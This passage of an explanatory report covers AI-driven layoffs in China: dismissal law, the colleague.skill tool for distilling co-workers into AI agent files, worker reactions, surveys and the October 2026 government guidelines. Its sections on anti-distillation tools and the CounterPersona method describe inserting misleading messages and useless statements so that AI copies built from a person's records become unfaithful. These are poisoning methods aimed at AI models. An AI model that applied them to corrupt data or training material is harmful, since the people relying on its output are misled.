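An employer can also wait for a contract to expire. It then owes N in severance, unless it offered to renew on the same or better terms and the worker refused. This works best with newer staff, because someone who wants to stay after two consecutive fixed-term contracts, or after ten years, is generally entitled to an open-ended contract. Hiring fewer graduates requires no severance.

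### Does the law protect workers in practice?

Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state lacks the capacity to enforce its laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing in Munich, said in the same report that China's law is to some extent more protective than Germany's or America's. They can both be right, because strong legal protections are of little use to workers who can't wait a year for their case to be resolved.

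Dismissal law depends less on inspectors than working-hour limits do, because a dismissed worker can bring a claim. Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, 61.68% more than the year before. Many workers there are evidently willing to sue, though the figure doesn't show how many won or how many cases involved AI.

The dispute procedure also helps workers in some ways. Under the *劳动争议调解仲裁法* (Labour Dispute Mediation and Arbitration Law, 2007), an employer that holds relevant evidence must produce it or bear the consequences of withholding it. Ten or more workers with the same claim can choose representatives to pursue it for them. But a dispute must go to arbitration before it reaches a court, and an employer that loses in arbitration can usually sue and then appeal, as the companies in Beijing and Hangzhou did.

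Many workers never file for arbitration. ChinaTalk reports that some fear an arbitration record will hurt their chances of finding another job, a particular risk for an engineer near 35. They can try to settle through negotiation or mediation instead, and the published rulings should strengthen their position because the employer now has more reason to expect to lose in arbitration. But their position is weaker if the employer knows they are afraid of having a record.

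#### Is 2N a large enough penalty?

An employer that loses a case pays 2N, double the statutory severance. Some Zhihu users complained that such an employer only pays what it owed anyway, which is not quite right, but the extra cost is small if few people sue.

Suppose a company dismisses ten programmers like the one in the example, claiming a major change, and pays each of them 150,000 yuan. If three sue and each wins another 130,000, the company pays an extra 390,000 yuan, which is less than two months' wages for the ten. Its total is 1.89 million yuan, leaving aside legal fees, whereas paying all ten 2N from the start would have cost 2.6 million. The company would lose money by this approach only if almost all of them sued and won.

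Reinstatement is a bigger threat, because the company would have to resume paying a salary it wanted to cut. But it may not be very realistic, since the employer has often abolished the job and few people want to return to a boss who tried to get rid of them. The reports on the four cases mention only money, not reinstatement.

#### Outsourced workers

The rulings help outsourced workers least, because a tech firm that sends them back to their supplier has not dismissed them. Suppliers must give dispatched workers, who are formally on loan to the firm, contracts of at least two years and pay them between assignments. But the law sets that pay at the local minimum wage, which makes it cheap to push workers out without formally dismissing them. A tech firm that harms a dispatched worker by breaking the dispatch rules shares liability with the supplier. Workers don't have that protection if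 their supplier sells the firm a service instead of lending it staff.

The reasoning that protected Zhou, whose own employer had chosen to adopt AI, might also not protect outsourced workers. When a tech firm adopts AI and cancels a contract, the supplier that employs them can argue that the decision was entirely outside its control. The supplier would still have to look for another assignment and negotiate before dismissing anyone, and a tribunal might decide that losing clients is a normal risk of its business. None of the four published cases involved an outsourced worker.

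## How did workers respond?

Most Chinese office workers who feared AI responded by learning to use it. A few went to arbitration or left the industry, but no organised campaign reached the scale of 996.ICU in 2019. The most visible reaction was a burst of jokes and small programs after the release of colleague.skill, a tool for turning what a co-worker knows and does into instructions for an AI agent.

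### Four hours' work

Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, put colleague.skill on GitHub on 30 March 2026. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* reports that he told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that he had made it on a whim in under four hours. The project had more than 6,600 stars after five days, according to The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026). It passed 20,000 on 13 August, according to its later description page, *colleague-skill* (2026).

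The tool took four hours to build because it relies on an existing AI model. The software is mainly a set of instructions for that model, plus small programs that collect and file material. According to the April version of the project page, *colleague.skill* (titanwings, 2026; titanwings is Zhou's GitHub account), the user types in a nickname, a job and some personality labels, then adds source material. The tool can fetch someone's messages from the office apps Feishu and Slack, and it also reads emails, PDFs and screenshots.

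*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model sorts this material into two files. The first covers the person's work, including procedures, standards and rules of thumb. An engineer's old code reviews might produce a checklist that puts login security and data leaks ahead of minor problems. The second covers how the person talks and deals with other people. An agent can load both files or only the work file. If the copy gets something wrong, the user can type "he would not say that", and the tool records the situation, the wrong answer and a better one.

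### Parody or tool?

Some accounts treat colleague.skill as a joke and others as a serious product. The April page supports both views. It opens with a mock complaint that AI developers are "traitors to the codebase", and its personality labels include "blame-shifter" and "procrastinator". In the demonstration, someone asks a copy of an imaginary ByteDance engineer whether it caused a bug, and it replies that there were other changes at the time. But the page also has instructions for connecting the tool to a company's real message archive.

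Zhou has consistently described a practical aim. He told reporters he wanted to keep the knowledge a team loses when someone leaves and to spare people repetitive work. He was uncomfortable when users began talking about "refining" their colleagues, according to an AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's May cover story.

The result depends largely on what the user enters. Every field is optional, so a user could enter only "procrastinator, Alibaba-style" and get a caricature, while one who uploaded three years of design documents and code reviews would get something closer to a handover manual. Most people who shared the joke probably never uploaded that much material, but an employer could.

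### What a copy could and couldn't do

A gaming media company in Shandong province made an AI copy of a former employee, with his consent. An anonymous source there told China Daily, in an article reprinted by Work in China, that the copy could answer routine questions, organise spreadsheets, prepare slides and send calendar invitations, but was not as smart as the real person. Li Qiang, the Zhaopin vice president, also thought such copies could handle only structured, routine tasks and were unlikely to cause layoffs in the short term, according to *同事.skill让赛博永生成为现实,但结果可能很残酷……*, a China Daily article on NetEase.

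Better evidence than this is scarce. The April page advertised a technical report with evaluation results from real-world use. But in their May paper, Zhou and colleagues left it to future studies to test whether a generated skill faithfully reproduces a person or improves anyone's work.

Skill files generally help agents. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with and without them on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of AI model and agent software. Curated files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points depending on the combination. A file that a model assembled from someone's chat history would probably help less.

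Chat histories also leave a lot out. *Anti Colleague-Skill*, zgjq's tool that supplies arguments against Zhou's project, overstates this when it argues that the most valuable knowledge never appears in chats, since people do sometimes explain their reasoning in writing. But an account manager may know, for example, that a certain client goes quiet just before cancelling an order. If she has only ever acted on this by phone, her messages won't contain it. A copy also stops learning once it is made.

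Even plentiful material may not be enough to simulate a person closely. Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known adviser on university admissions who died on 24 March 2026, left behind books and many interviews. The World of Chinese reports that developers who built simulators of him put the resemblance at only 50% to 60%, though it isn't clear how they measured it.

Workers can still lose their jobs to a poor AI copy if their employer thinks it is good enough, as Fei Zhaojun's bosses thought of AI programming in general. Those whose work is already standardised are most at risk, because their work contains less that a copy could miss.

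### "My desk has been cleared"

The episode produced a lot of slang. The World of Chinese collected these examples:

| Phrase | Literal meaning | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 炼化同事 (*liànhuà tóngshì*) | Refining a colleague | Turning a co-worker into a skill file |
| 赛博永生 (*sàibó yǒngshēng*) | Cyber immortality | What Zhou's slogan offered to departing staff |
| 赛博盗墓 (*sàibó dàomù*) | Cyber tomb raiding | Making money from an AI copy of a dead person |
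| 被毕业 (*bèi bìyè*) | Being graduated | Being laid off |

One joke went, "My skill has been uploaded, and my desk has been cleared." Another adapted a saying that comrades are a fire when together and stars when apart, making colleagues a skill when together and tokens when apart. Some users pointed out that colleague.skill is one letter away from colleague.kill. Others consoled themselves that certain colleagues would only make the AI worse.

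### Anti-distillation

Within a week of colleague.skill going viral, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released a tool to counter it. An employee who has to submit a skill file runs it through Deng's program first. The program estimates which parts would make the employee easiest to replace, swaps them for correct but useless statements, and saves the original as a private backup.

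kokimemo, in *Anti-distill Skill*, apparently Deng's own post about the tool, describes three strengths. The mildest keeps about 80% of the core knowledge and is meant for companies that check submissions carefully. The middle setting keeps 60%. The strongest keeps 40%, for companies that only check whether a file has arrived.

These percentages look like rough labels. When China Daily tried the tool on editorial guidance, it removed almost everything useful. The original advised writers to open a feature with a character in a specific scene and let that person's words or decisions reveal the theme, while the cleaned version said that an opening "can take different forms", depending on the desired effect.

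Luo and colleagues report that the tool attracted more than 4 million views within four days. Probably only a small fraction of viewers used it at work. Lu Cheng (a pseudonym), an AI researcher, made a gentler alternative called keep-a-hand.skill. It helps people identify what is hardest to replace, such as critical judgement, and hand over only the standard procedures. Colleague.skill's online gallery lists *本科生科研组反蒸馏.skill*, a template for undergraduates whose supervisors want to distil them before they leave the lab.

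All of these tools clean only the file an employee hands over. The company may already hold years of the employee's emails and chats, and can make its own skill file from those.

*CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for employees who can't alter their old records but can still add new ones. The method adds misleading messages. An AI model first estimates from the existing records which way the person leans on 16 traits, such as politeness, orderliness and precision. It then reverses all 16, so a careful, polite engineer would get a careless, rude counterpart.

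Showing one reversed trait per message would take at least 16 messages. To save space, the method scores each pair of traits from 0 to 5 for how naturally one sentence could show both, then groups the traits that fit together. If each message showed four traits, four messages would cover them all. The model writes the messages to suit the surrounding conversation, then rewrites them so that the new behaviour looks like a settled habit.

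Wang and colleagues found that this made the resulting copies less faithful across several AI models, but in a real office, colleagues would have to read the rude messages. The method also mainly disguises someone's personality and style. The old records would still show how the engineer fixed the payment system, which is what most employers want.

### Who owns what a worker knows?

Chinese lawyers mostly agree that design drawings and technical plans an employee makes for the job belong to the company, but that general ability built up over years of experience does not. Meng Zedong, a Beijing lawyer, told China Daily that a person's way of thinking, communication habits and work experience are private, and that a company can't train AI on them without the person's knowledge. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, thinks unwritten know-how should in principle belong to the worker,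 but he called the subject a legal grey zone.

A skill file falls somewhere between a company's records and a worker's own knowledge. Suppose an engineer has written 300 code-review comments in six years. The company can keep the comments, and the engineer can take what she learned to her next job. But these rights don't settle whether the company can extract her judgement from the comments and keep using it after she leaves. Both sides can hold the same knowledge, so the practical dispute is more about permission to copy it and who gets paid than about exclusive ownership.

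The strongest legal limits come from privacy and personality law, not intellectual property law. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets employers process staff data when necessary for managing personnel, such as running payroll. Wang Yegang, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, argues that training an AI copy of an employee usually doesn't qualify. Song Xiaoran, a Beijing lawyer, told Caixin Global that such training needs explicit authorisation. Others consider the question unsettled. Employees may also not feel free to refuse when their boss asks for consent.

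An AI copy may also infringe a person's rights under the Civil Code if the public can recognise that person from its voice, image or way of speaking. This rule is more useful to Li Yao, the former video editor whose old employer cloned her voice, than to a programmer whose checklist is now run without his name on it.

In principle, someone who discovers a copy can demand that the company delete the data, destroy the model, apologise and pay compensation, but proving that the copy exists is much harder. Former employees lose access to the company's systems, so they usually have to infer what went into an AI from its output. Li Yao spends her evenings scrolling through video advertisements, listening for her own voice and taking screenshots. When a platform removes one advertisement, a new version soon appears. Yu Zehui, a Beijing lawyer, told Luo and colleagues that it is equally hard to prove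 that a layoff was related to distillation.

Wang Tianyu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences supports "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value their extracted skills produce. This would avoid the question of exclusive ownership, but it would still require working out how much of an agent's output came from one person's contribution, such as 300 comments.

### Adapting, and leaving

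The Straits Times' *Sink or swim* interviewed more than 30 workers and job seekers in mainland China and Hong Kong. They were anxious about being replaced but showed little sign of resisting AI, and most used it daily. Joshua Zhang, a 40-year-old software tester from Nanjing, uses his company's AI models to write test procedures. He expects AI to replace him, perhaps in five or ten years, and said "worrying is useless". Ma Yong, a packaging designer with more than 20 years' experience, saw no alternative to learning the tools his clients already used.

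Others have tried to develop skills that AI lacks. Shi Zhengdong, a doctoral student in Nanjing, is working on his interpersonal skills. This is sensible for one person, but it may not protect a large profession, because a company needs only a limited number of programmers who are good with clients.

Some workers probably hid how much AI was doing for them, to avoid getting more work, but this is hard to document. Staff at companies that demanded proof of AI use had an incentive to exaggerate it instead. They included Li Zhao, the e-commerce worker who had to report her efficiency gains every week.

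The documented departures are individual cases, and nobody seems to have counted how many people took each route. Wang Zhicheng, the scriptwriter, left to set up on his own. AI makes a one-person company easier to run because the owner can produce text, pictures and video without hiring anyone. Competitors can do the same, which pushes down prices. Chen Yuxi, an actress in short dramas, had cut her fee by a third by March 2026, but production teams were offering only half her former daily pay.

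Wu Qiong, the analyst who had automated her own reports, moved into traditional manufacturing for 30% less pay. Government jobs are another option, and a higher age limit for the civil service exam opened them to people up to 38, but there is no good evidence on how many tech workers were hired.

A few workers fought their dismissals, including the quality supervisor in Hangzhou who won in two courts. Others protested more quietly. Xu Ran (a pseudonym), an intern at a large tech company, handed over the skill files her employer required at the end of her placement, but in the last document she added a plea for people using technology to keep asking whether it serves humanity.

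Fortune (2026) reports that fear of losing jobs, along with the long housing slump, has held back consumer spending in China. This includes fear of job loss from any cause, so it is unknown how much of the effect is due to AI.

### Two surveys, both at 85%

In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, over 85% of people polled in China thought AI did more good than harm, compared with less than 45% in the United States, according to the magazine Asterisk. But when the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing surveyed about 11,800 working professionals in 2025, 85.5% said they might lose their jobs to AI within three years.

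The two results are compatible because one question was about AI's overall effects and the other was about the respondent's own job. Someone who sees a 10% chance of losing their job to AI could also honestly agree that it might happen. The surveys covered different groups, but if the same people had answered both questions, at least 70% of them would have had to believe both that AI does more good than harm and that it might cost them their jobs.

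Some of the optimism is surely real. China had no high-speed rail in 2003 and about 50,000 km by 2025, and mobile payments reached people who had never held a bank card. A 32-year-old software researcher in Beijing told The Straits Times that AI was the next Industrial Revolution and compared displaced workers to carriage drivers who could learn to drive cars.

China's mix of jobs could also explain much of the gap between Chinese and American attitudes to AI. A rough calculation in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* puts the share of workers whose jobs need physical presence or manual skill at about 72% in China and 47% in the United States. A bus driver or a nurse can like chatbots without seeing them as a threat to their job, which could be why programmers are more worried than the national polls suggest. Young people starting white-collar careers are particularly exposed.

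People may tick "more benefits than drawbacks" in a survey because they find AI useful or because refusing it seems pointless. Asterisk points out that most polls can't distinguish such enthusiasm from resignation. Luo Yang, an interpreter in Beijing, told The Straits Times that she supported the government's AI push because the trend was inevitable.

#### The last bus

Asterisk traces this resignation to the 1990s. More than 24 million workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999 as the government closed or restructured state companies. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. Many also lost the housing, medical care and childcare that came with their jobs. Most were in their forties and fifties, and the foreign firms arriving in China preferred graduates and young migrants.

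The same reforms made other people rich, especially around the Pearl River in the south. Those who did well, and many who didn't, came to see failure as a personal fault. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will never get another. People once saw English lessons as that opportunity, and later coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside tech company offices to have engineers install OpenClaw on their devices, despite official security warnings.

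This explains the rush to learn AI better than it explains the favourable polls. A 30-year-old programmer was a small child in 1999 and would know about the layoffs mainly from relatives. If memories of the layoffs matter, people in the north-east should answer polls differently from people in the south, where the reforms brought more gains. But Xiang thinks the mentality has since spread across the country, so a small regional difference wouldn't rule out this explanation.

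### Why there was no second 996.ICU

Within weeks, the 996.ICU page collected about ten times as many stars as colleague.skill had after four and a half months. Its contributors also worked together to expose employers and stop them from using the contributors' code.

The anti-distillation tools protect workers individually. If nine members of a ten-person team submit useless files and the tenth submits an honest one, the company may have most of what it needs. It also learns which employee is the most cooperative. To prevent this, the whole team would have to agree to withhold its knowledge, and nobody seems to have organised that publicly.

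Limits on protest are part of the reason. China has only one legal trade union organisation, which answers to the Communist Party, and workers who organise outside it take a serious risk. Several Chinese browsers blocked 996.ICU in 2019, so programmers knew that a popular campaign could be blocked. But the authorities did not suppress the subject. China Daily, a state newspaper, published Deng's complaint that distillation is unfair. Most of the professionals in the Cheung Kong survey also told a business school that they might lose their jobs, so fear of speaking out is less likely to explain the favourable polls.

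The 2019 campaigners could also point to a simple legal limit on overtime that their employers were plainly breaking, whereas no comparable rule forbids a company from adopting AI. And employers at the time were competing for their skills. By 2026, a programmer who complained had reason to worry about the next round of layoffs, and learning to use the agent probably seemed safer.

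## What did economists and officials propose?

In October 2026 the Chinese government published guidelines on AI and employment, nine months after its labour ministry promised a policy. The guidelines encourage companies to warn and retrain workers but impose very few requirements. Economists, lawmakers and a union official had suggested stronger measures, including a levy to fund unemployment benefits, special unemployment insurance and a basic income, but the guidelines include none of these.

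### Two targets

In August 2025, the State Council published AI Plus, the government's plan to spread AI through the economy, with adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Scanlon (2026) explains in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* that officials see fast adoption as essential to growth because the working-age population is shrinking, consumers are spending little and the property crisis has dragged on.

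The government also wants to keep urban unemployment at or below about 5.5%. In June 2026 The Wire China put the rate at around 5% and reported that the country was on track to add 12 million urban jobs by the end of the year.

For decades, growth made up for most job losses in China. GDP per person rose 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and Sheehan guesses that officials expected growth to make up for job losses from AI too.

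Officials could meet both targets even if tech workers did badly. A company that gives its accountants a chatbot has adopted AI whether or not it dismisses any of them. The unemployment rate can also stay low while people move into worse jobs, because anyone who does an hour's paid work in the survey week counts as employed. Deng, a 38-year-old licensed accountant in Beijing, lost his job at a state-owned securities firm after refusing a 30% pay cut. A year and 27 interviews later, he was delivering food for two platforms and earning about 160 yuan ($24) on a good day. In most weeks he would count as employed in the official survey.

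### What employers told He Lifeng

The Wall Street Journal reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng had asked large employers how AI would affect their staffing, and that some expected to lose 30% or more of their jobs. Semafor's *China tries to balances AI push with job displacement fears*, which relays the Journal's account without independently confirming it, says the conversations took place in 2025 and left him "shaken".

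The 30% figure is a forecast by some employers, so it can't be applied to the whole economy. The period it covers is also unclear. A 30% cut over two years would be a crisis, but over ten years it would be about 3.5% a year, and a company could manage much of that by not replacing people who retire or resign.

Accounts of what officials did next differ. The Wire China, citing the Journal, reported that they told tech companies to avoid layoffs. DIGITIMES's *China bars AI as official reason for layoffs* cites executives who described an instruction to justify any cuts as unrelated to AI. The first order might save jobs, while the second would mainly change the reasons companies give for layoffs. It would also make the government's data worse, since companies would have to hide the effect officials wanted to monitor.

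### The October guidelines

On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry announced it would issue official documents on AI and employment, ChinaTalk reported. The ministry also promised to speed up work on a system for monitoring AI's effect on jobs, according to The Next Web's *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to protect labour rights*.

The first documents that followed were fairly general. In June the State Council issued an employment plan for 2026 to 2030, whose passage on AI is mostly about creating jobs (*国务院印发规划：推动人工智能赋能就业*, in the state newspaper 科技日报, Science and Technology Daily). In July the labour ministry and three other bodies called for a faster start to the assessment system in joint opinions on AI, 界面新闻 (Jiemian News) reported. In September the industry ministry issued a plan for AI in the software industry, which 第一财经 (Yicai) described as promoting employment-friendly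 development.

On 10 October, Vice-Minister Li Zhong announced an initiative on AI and jobs, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). The General Office of the State Council published its guidelines on 23 October. These are almost certainly the policy the ministry had promised, although they came from a higher level of government.

Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) counts 18 tasks in six areas. Many concern job creation, such as loans for companies, new AI occupations, and data-labelling work for central and western provinces. These are the main provisions on job losses in the full text:

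| Provision | Who would act | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| A "buffer period", with advance warning for affected workers and help to change jobs | Companies | Encouraged, with no minimum length |
| Employment risk assessments for AI projects | Officials who review the projects | Expected for "market access" projects that could cost many jobs, looser for others |
| Caution over AI in labour-intensive industries | Ministries and local governments | No numerical limit |
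| Job-hunting help and training for people who lose work to AI | Local governments | Available to those who qualify under existing rules |
| A special survey of AI's effect on employment | Government | Expected, with no date |

The risk assessments, which look like the strictest provision, probably don't cover most programmers. "Market access" appears to mean areas where a company needs official permission to operate, which would include robotaxis. A tech firm doesn't need permission to buy coding agents for its own engineers, so it would normally come under the looser rule.

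The buffer period fits tech firms better. When an employer orders its staff to use an agent, it could also tell them which jobs might go. But the General Office set no penalty for companies that give no warning, and it did not say whether "affected workers" includes contractors. It also set no new limits on working hours. It told officials to press companies to respect workers' existing rights to pay, rest and leave, and to act against algorithms that violate the right to rest.

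According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, the government wants AI deployed first in sectors with labour shortages or dangerous work. This is sensible in an ageing country, because a robot that does a job nobody wants doesn't put anyone out of work. But the policy does little for front-end developers, whose jobs are neither dangerous nor hard to fill.

### Insurance and a grace period

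In March 2025, Liu Qingfeng, who founded the speech-recognition company iFlytek and sits in China's parliament, suggested special unemployment insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI. He also wanted a grace period of six to 12 months for layoffs.

Employers would pay for the grace period. The extra wages for a programmer earning 20,000 yuan a month would come to 120,000 to 240,000 yuan, although the company would get some work in return. Current law requires only 30 days' notice for most no-fault dismissals. A firm could avoid the cost by letting contracts expire or sending outsourced workers back to their supplier.

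The insurance could be cheap at first. If 2% of insured workers made a claim each year and received half their pay for six months, premiums would come to 0.5% of payroll. But AI may affect a whole occupation at once. If 10% made a claim, premiums would have to rise to 2.5% of payroll, just as many employers were struggling.

A harder problem is deciding who qualifies. Wu Qiong had automated her own reports, but her employer was also losing money, so an insurer could reasonably argue that she didn't lose her job because of AI. If officials did tell companies not to cite AI when explaining layoffs, an employer could hardly sign a form naming it as the cause. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on why the employer cut the job.

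Liu also suggested requiring companies that use a lot of AI to provide data on the jobs it replaces, with pilots around the Yangtze and Pearl rivers. This may be his most useful idea, since nobody has such data, but it depends on companies reporting honestly.

### A cap and a levy

Lü Guoquan, chief of staff at the official trade union federation, highlighted practices in Spain, South Korea and Japan that China could adopt. One bars companies from replacing more than 30% of the workers in a single position. Another requires companies to spend part of their savings from automation on training, and a third is an extra tax of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits.

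The cap is easy to understand but easy to get around. A company with 100 testers could replace 30, then 21 of the remaining 70, then 14 of the remaining 49, leaving 35 after three rounds. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to a fixed starting number over several years. Companies could also merge job titles, as some of Li Meng's prospective employers did with design and video editing, or leave vacancies unfilled.

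How much the levy would cost companies depends on what the government taxed, which ChinaTalk's account doesn't make clear. Suppose a company with revenue of 1 billion yuan saves 10 million by automating. A levy on revenue would cost it 5 million to 30 million yuan, up to three times what it saved. A levy on the savings would raise only 50,000 to 300,000 yuan, at most 15 months' pay for one programmer. Taxing the savings is fairer, but tax officials would have to work out how much of a company's lower costs came from AI.

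### Impact assessments

Ma Yide, a legal scholar and member of parliament, wants large companies to report which roles an AI system will affect and how they will retrain people, much as builders submit environmental reviews. He told Sangdan Baimu and Tang that this would give policymakers early warning without creating "hurdles for technological development". He also wants the social security system to recognise "technological unemployment" and provide longer benefits and training subsidies for it.

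The reports would cost little compared with a grace period, but the comparison with environmental reviews is a bit loose. A dam takes years to plan and stays where it is, whereas OpenClaw spread through offices within weeks, and a company can change what it uses an agent for at any time. Companies would also have an incentive to predict few layoffs, because they would be reporting to a government that dislikes layoffs.

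The October guidelines contain a weaker version of this idea. Officials assess certain projects during review, but companies have no general duty to report. A stronger version could also include figures collected afterward, such as how many people did a job before a company introduced the agent and a year later, which would be harder to disguise.

### Cai Fang's larger programme

Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, expects more disruption than the others. In February 2026 he argued that AI would match or exceed human intelligence in the not-too-distant future and increasingly replace all human jobs. Scanlon reports that he called on the government to raise social spending, explore a universal basic income, and subsidise work that people value even though it is inefficient, such as the performing arts and physical bookshops.

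Unlike special insurance, a basic income does not require anyone to prove that AI took their job. But paying 1,000 yuan a month to each of China's 725 million workers would cost 8.7 trillion yuan a year, and a universal scheme would cost more because it would also cover children and pensioners. The payment would still be small for someone with a big-city mortgage. Subsidising a million jobs at 50,000 yuan each would cost far less, at 50 billion yuan a year, but few laid-off engineers would want jobs such as bookshop work.

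Cai also favours "U-shaped" investment in people, with the most money going to early childhood and to retraining later in life. He told a seminar that AI would hit young and older workers especially hard, because young workers' entry-level skills lose value and older workers fall behind technically. The East is Read's *Cai Fang* describes investment in human capital as central to his latest book.

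Retraining is the most popular proposal and the one the government has taken up most fully. It works only if there are jobs for retrained workers. Xia Xue had already moved into AI video editing when her employer laid her off. Jack Linzhou Xing, a researcher at Harvard, told The Wire China that the work hardest to replace with AI relies on knowledge people build up over years, which would be difficult to teach in a short course. Bai Guo of the China Europe International Business School doubts that many new positions will appear and thinks income redistribution "will be a must".

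### Who would pay?

| Proposal | Who would pay | In the October guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Employers | Encouraged, with no set length |
| AI unemployment insurance | Probably employers, workers and the state | No |
| Cap on replacement | Employers, through wages | No |
| Automation levy | Companies | No |
| Impact assessments | Companies and reviewing officials | Partly |
| Retraining | Mostly local governments | Yes |
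| Basic income | The state | No |

Local governments fund most public services in China, but much of the tax revenue goes to the central government, and many local governments are deep in debt. ChinaTalk quotes a saying that officials used to guarantee civil servants six months' pay a year and try for eight, but now guarantee three and try for six. A city that short of money is unlikely to offer good courses to laid-off programmers just because the General Office encourages it.

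The central government has supported displaced workers before, committing 100 billion yuan between 2016 and 2020 for about 1.3 million coal workers, or roughly 77,000 yuan each. It expected local governments to add similar sums. In Wuhai, a coal city in Inner Mongolia, the money helped pay for severance and early retirement. The city also attracted chemical companies, which by 2020 employed more people than coal mining did.

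At the same rate of 77,000 yuan per worker, supporting 200,000 laid-off software workers would cost the central government about 15 billion yuan. The state could afford that, although 77,000 yuan is less than four months' pay for a programmer earning 20,000 a month. Supporting all 70 million people in jobs that Citi considers at high risk would cost about 5.4 trillion yuan, so the same approach would not work if AI displaced office workers throughout the economy. It is also less obvious this time which new industry a city should attract.

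Subsidising employers to hire people has a poor record. In a 2023 study cited by ChinaTalk, economists found that employment rose when companies received government subsidies, but the gains reversed a year later. One Zhihu user described a company that each year had to hire hundreds of graduates it didn't need, most of whom had left or lost their jobs after 12 months.

Making companies pay would avoid relying on local budgets, but many companies are in price wars and have little money to spare. Lü's proposal to reserve part of the savings from automation for training is the easiest to defend, because a company would pay only if AI had saved it money.

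### The case against slowing down

Slower AI adoption by Chinese companies could eliminate more jobs than it saves if foreign rivals don't also hold back. For example, a software exporter with 100 employees might keep its customers by using AI and need 80 people. Without AI, it would have to charge more, lose 40% of its orders and soon need only 60 people, so a rule meant to protect 20 jobs would eliminate 40. This argument is strong for exporters but much weaker for a food delivery company whose competitors all face the same Chinese rules.

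Many officials and executives also expect AI to create new work. *China hopes AI deployment will boost productivity* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Gulf Today, describes plans presented to parliament in March that relied on AI's "job-creation" effect to offset ageing and slow growth. Some Chinese optimists accept that job losses may come before new jobs but think the government can manage the gap, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document*. The World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace* argues that AI has so far reorganised tasks more than it has replaced jobs.

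Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) in November that there was no need to exaggerate anxiety about AI replacing workers, because tourism and modern services keep creating jobs. But in the same interview he said the internet's main value was connecting people, whereas AI stands out for its ability to replace them.

The optimists have historically been right about total employment, but workers who lose their jobs may not get the new ones. In his book, Cai writes that "job destruction is almost always greater than and precedes job creation". Shen Yan of Peking University adds that many positions AI creates require highly specialised skills, so they can't make up for the ordinary jobs that disappear. Location can also be a barrier. For example, a data-labelling centre in a western province would create jobs, but a 38-year-old engineer with a mortgage in Beijing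 is unlikely to move there.

Some people doubt that the state can pursue both aims. Jeffrey Wilson, a labour lawyer in Shanghai, asked The Wire China how it could protect employees and also make its companies "very, very competitive" in AI. Scanlon thinks concern about jobs may slow adoption. Her best example is Wuhan, where taxi drivers petitioned the city in 2024 to restrict Baidu's robotaxis. The authorities then stopped approving new vehicles and expansion to other cities for several months.

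The Wuhan drivers could see the cars that threatened their work, and they complained together. A software team that shrinks through expired contracts is much less visible, and the authorities don't seem to have restricted coding agents in the same way. Shujing He of Plenum said in March that adoption appeared to take priority over preventing job losses. The October guidelines shift the balance slightly towards workers, though they probably help drivers and factory staff more than programmers.

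### Were officials silent?

The Daily Mirror accused the Communist Party of staying silent about the layoffs, according to the July IANS report. The newspaper also claimed that the government praised automation as a symbol of progress and had no policies to protect or retrain workers.

Party and state media have discussed at least the general issue of AI and jobs, contrary to the charge of silence. In November 2025 the Central Party School's newspaper, Study Times, discussed legislation to manage job losses from automation. After Beijing's labour bureau published the map-data case, a Xinhua commentary warned companies that profit from AI to protect their workers' jobs. On 30 April 2026 China Daily published a commentary by Liu Jindong, *Labor pains and AI gains not the only option*, which described colleague.skill as triggering "intense fears of job replacement".

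The strongest criticism came from Workers' Daily, the union federation's newspaper, which called in June for a "dam" to protect labour rights. Its editorial objected to the "distilling" of office workers' skills and to the opaque way platforms set couriers' pay. It argued that decisions to adopt AI only to reduce labour "should not be left entirely to market forces", according to Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights*.

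The claim about policy was closer to the truth. Workers already had dismissal law and some training schemes, and the labour ministry's joint opinions were in the news on 8 July, the day before the IANS report. But the dedicated policy was still three months away, and it was mostly encouragement. State media also do tend to put the good news first. Global Times' headline, *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026), puts job creation before job losses, as does Xinhua's opening sentence on the same document.

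The Daily Mirror had a stronger case on layoffs at particular companies. If the executives in the DIGITIMES report are right, officials told employers not to give AI as the reason for job cuts, even while the government was publicly discussing AI's threat to jobs.
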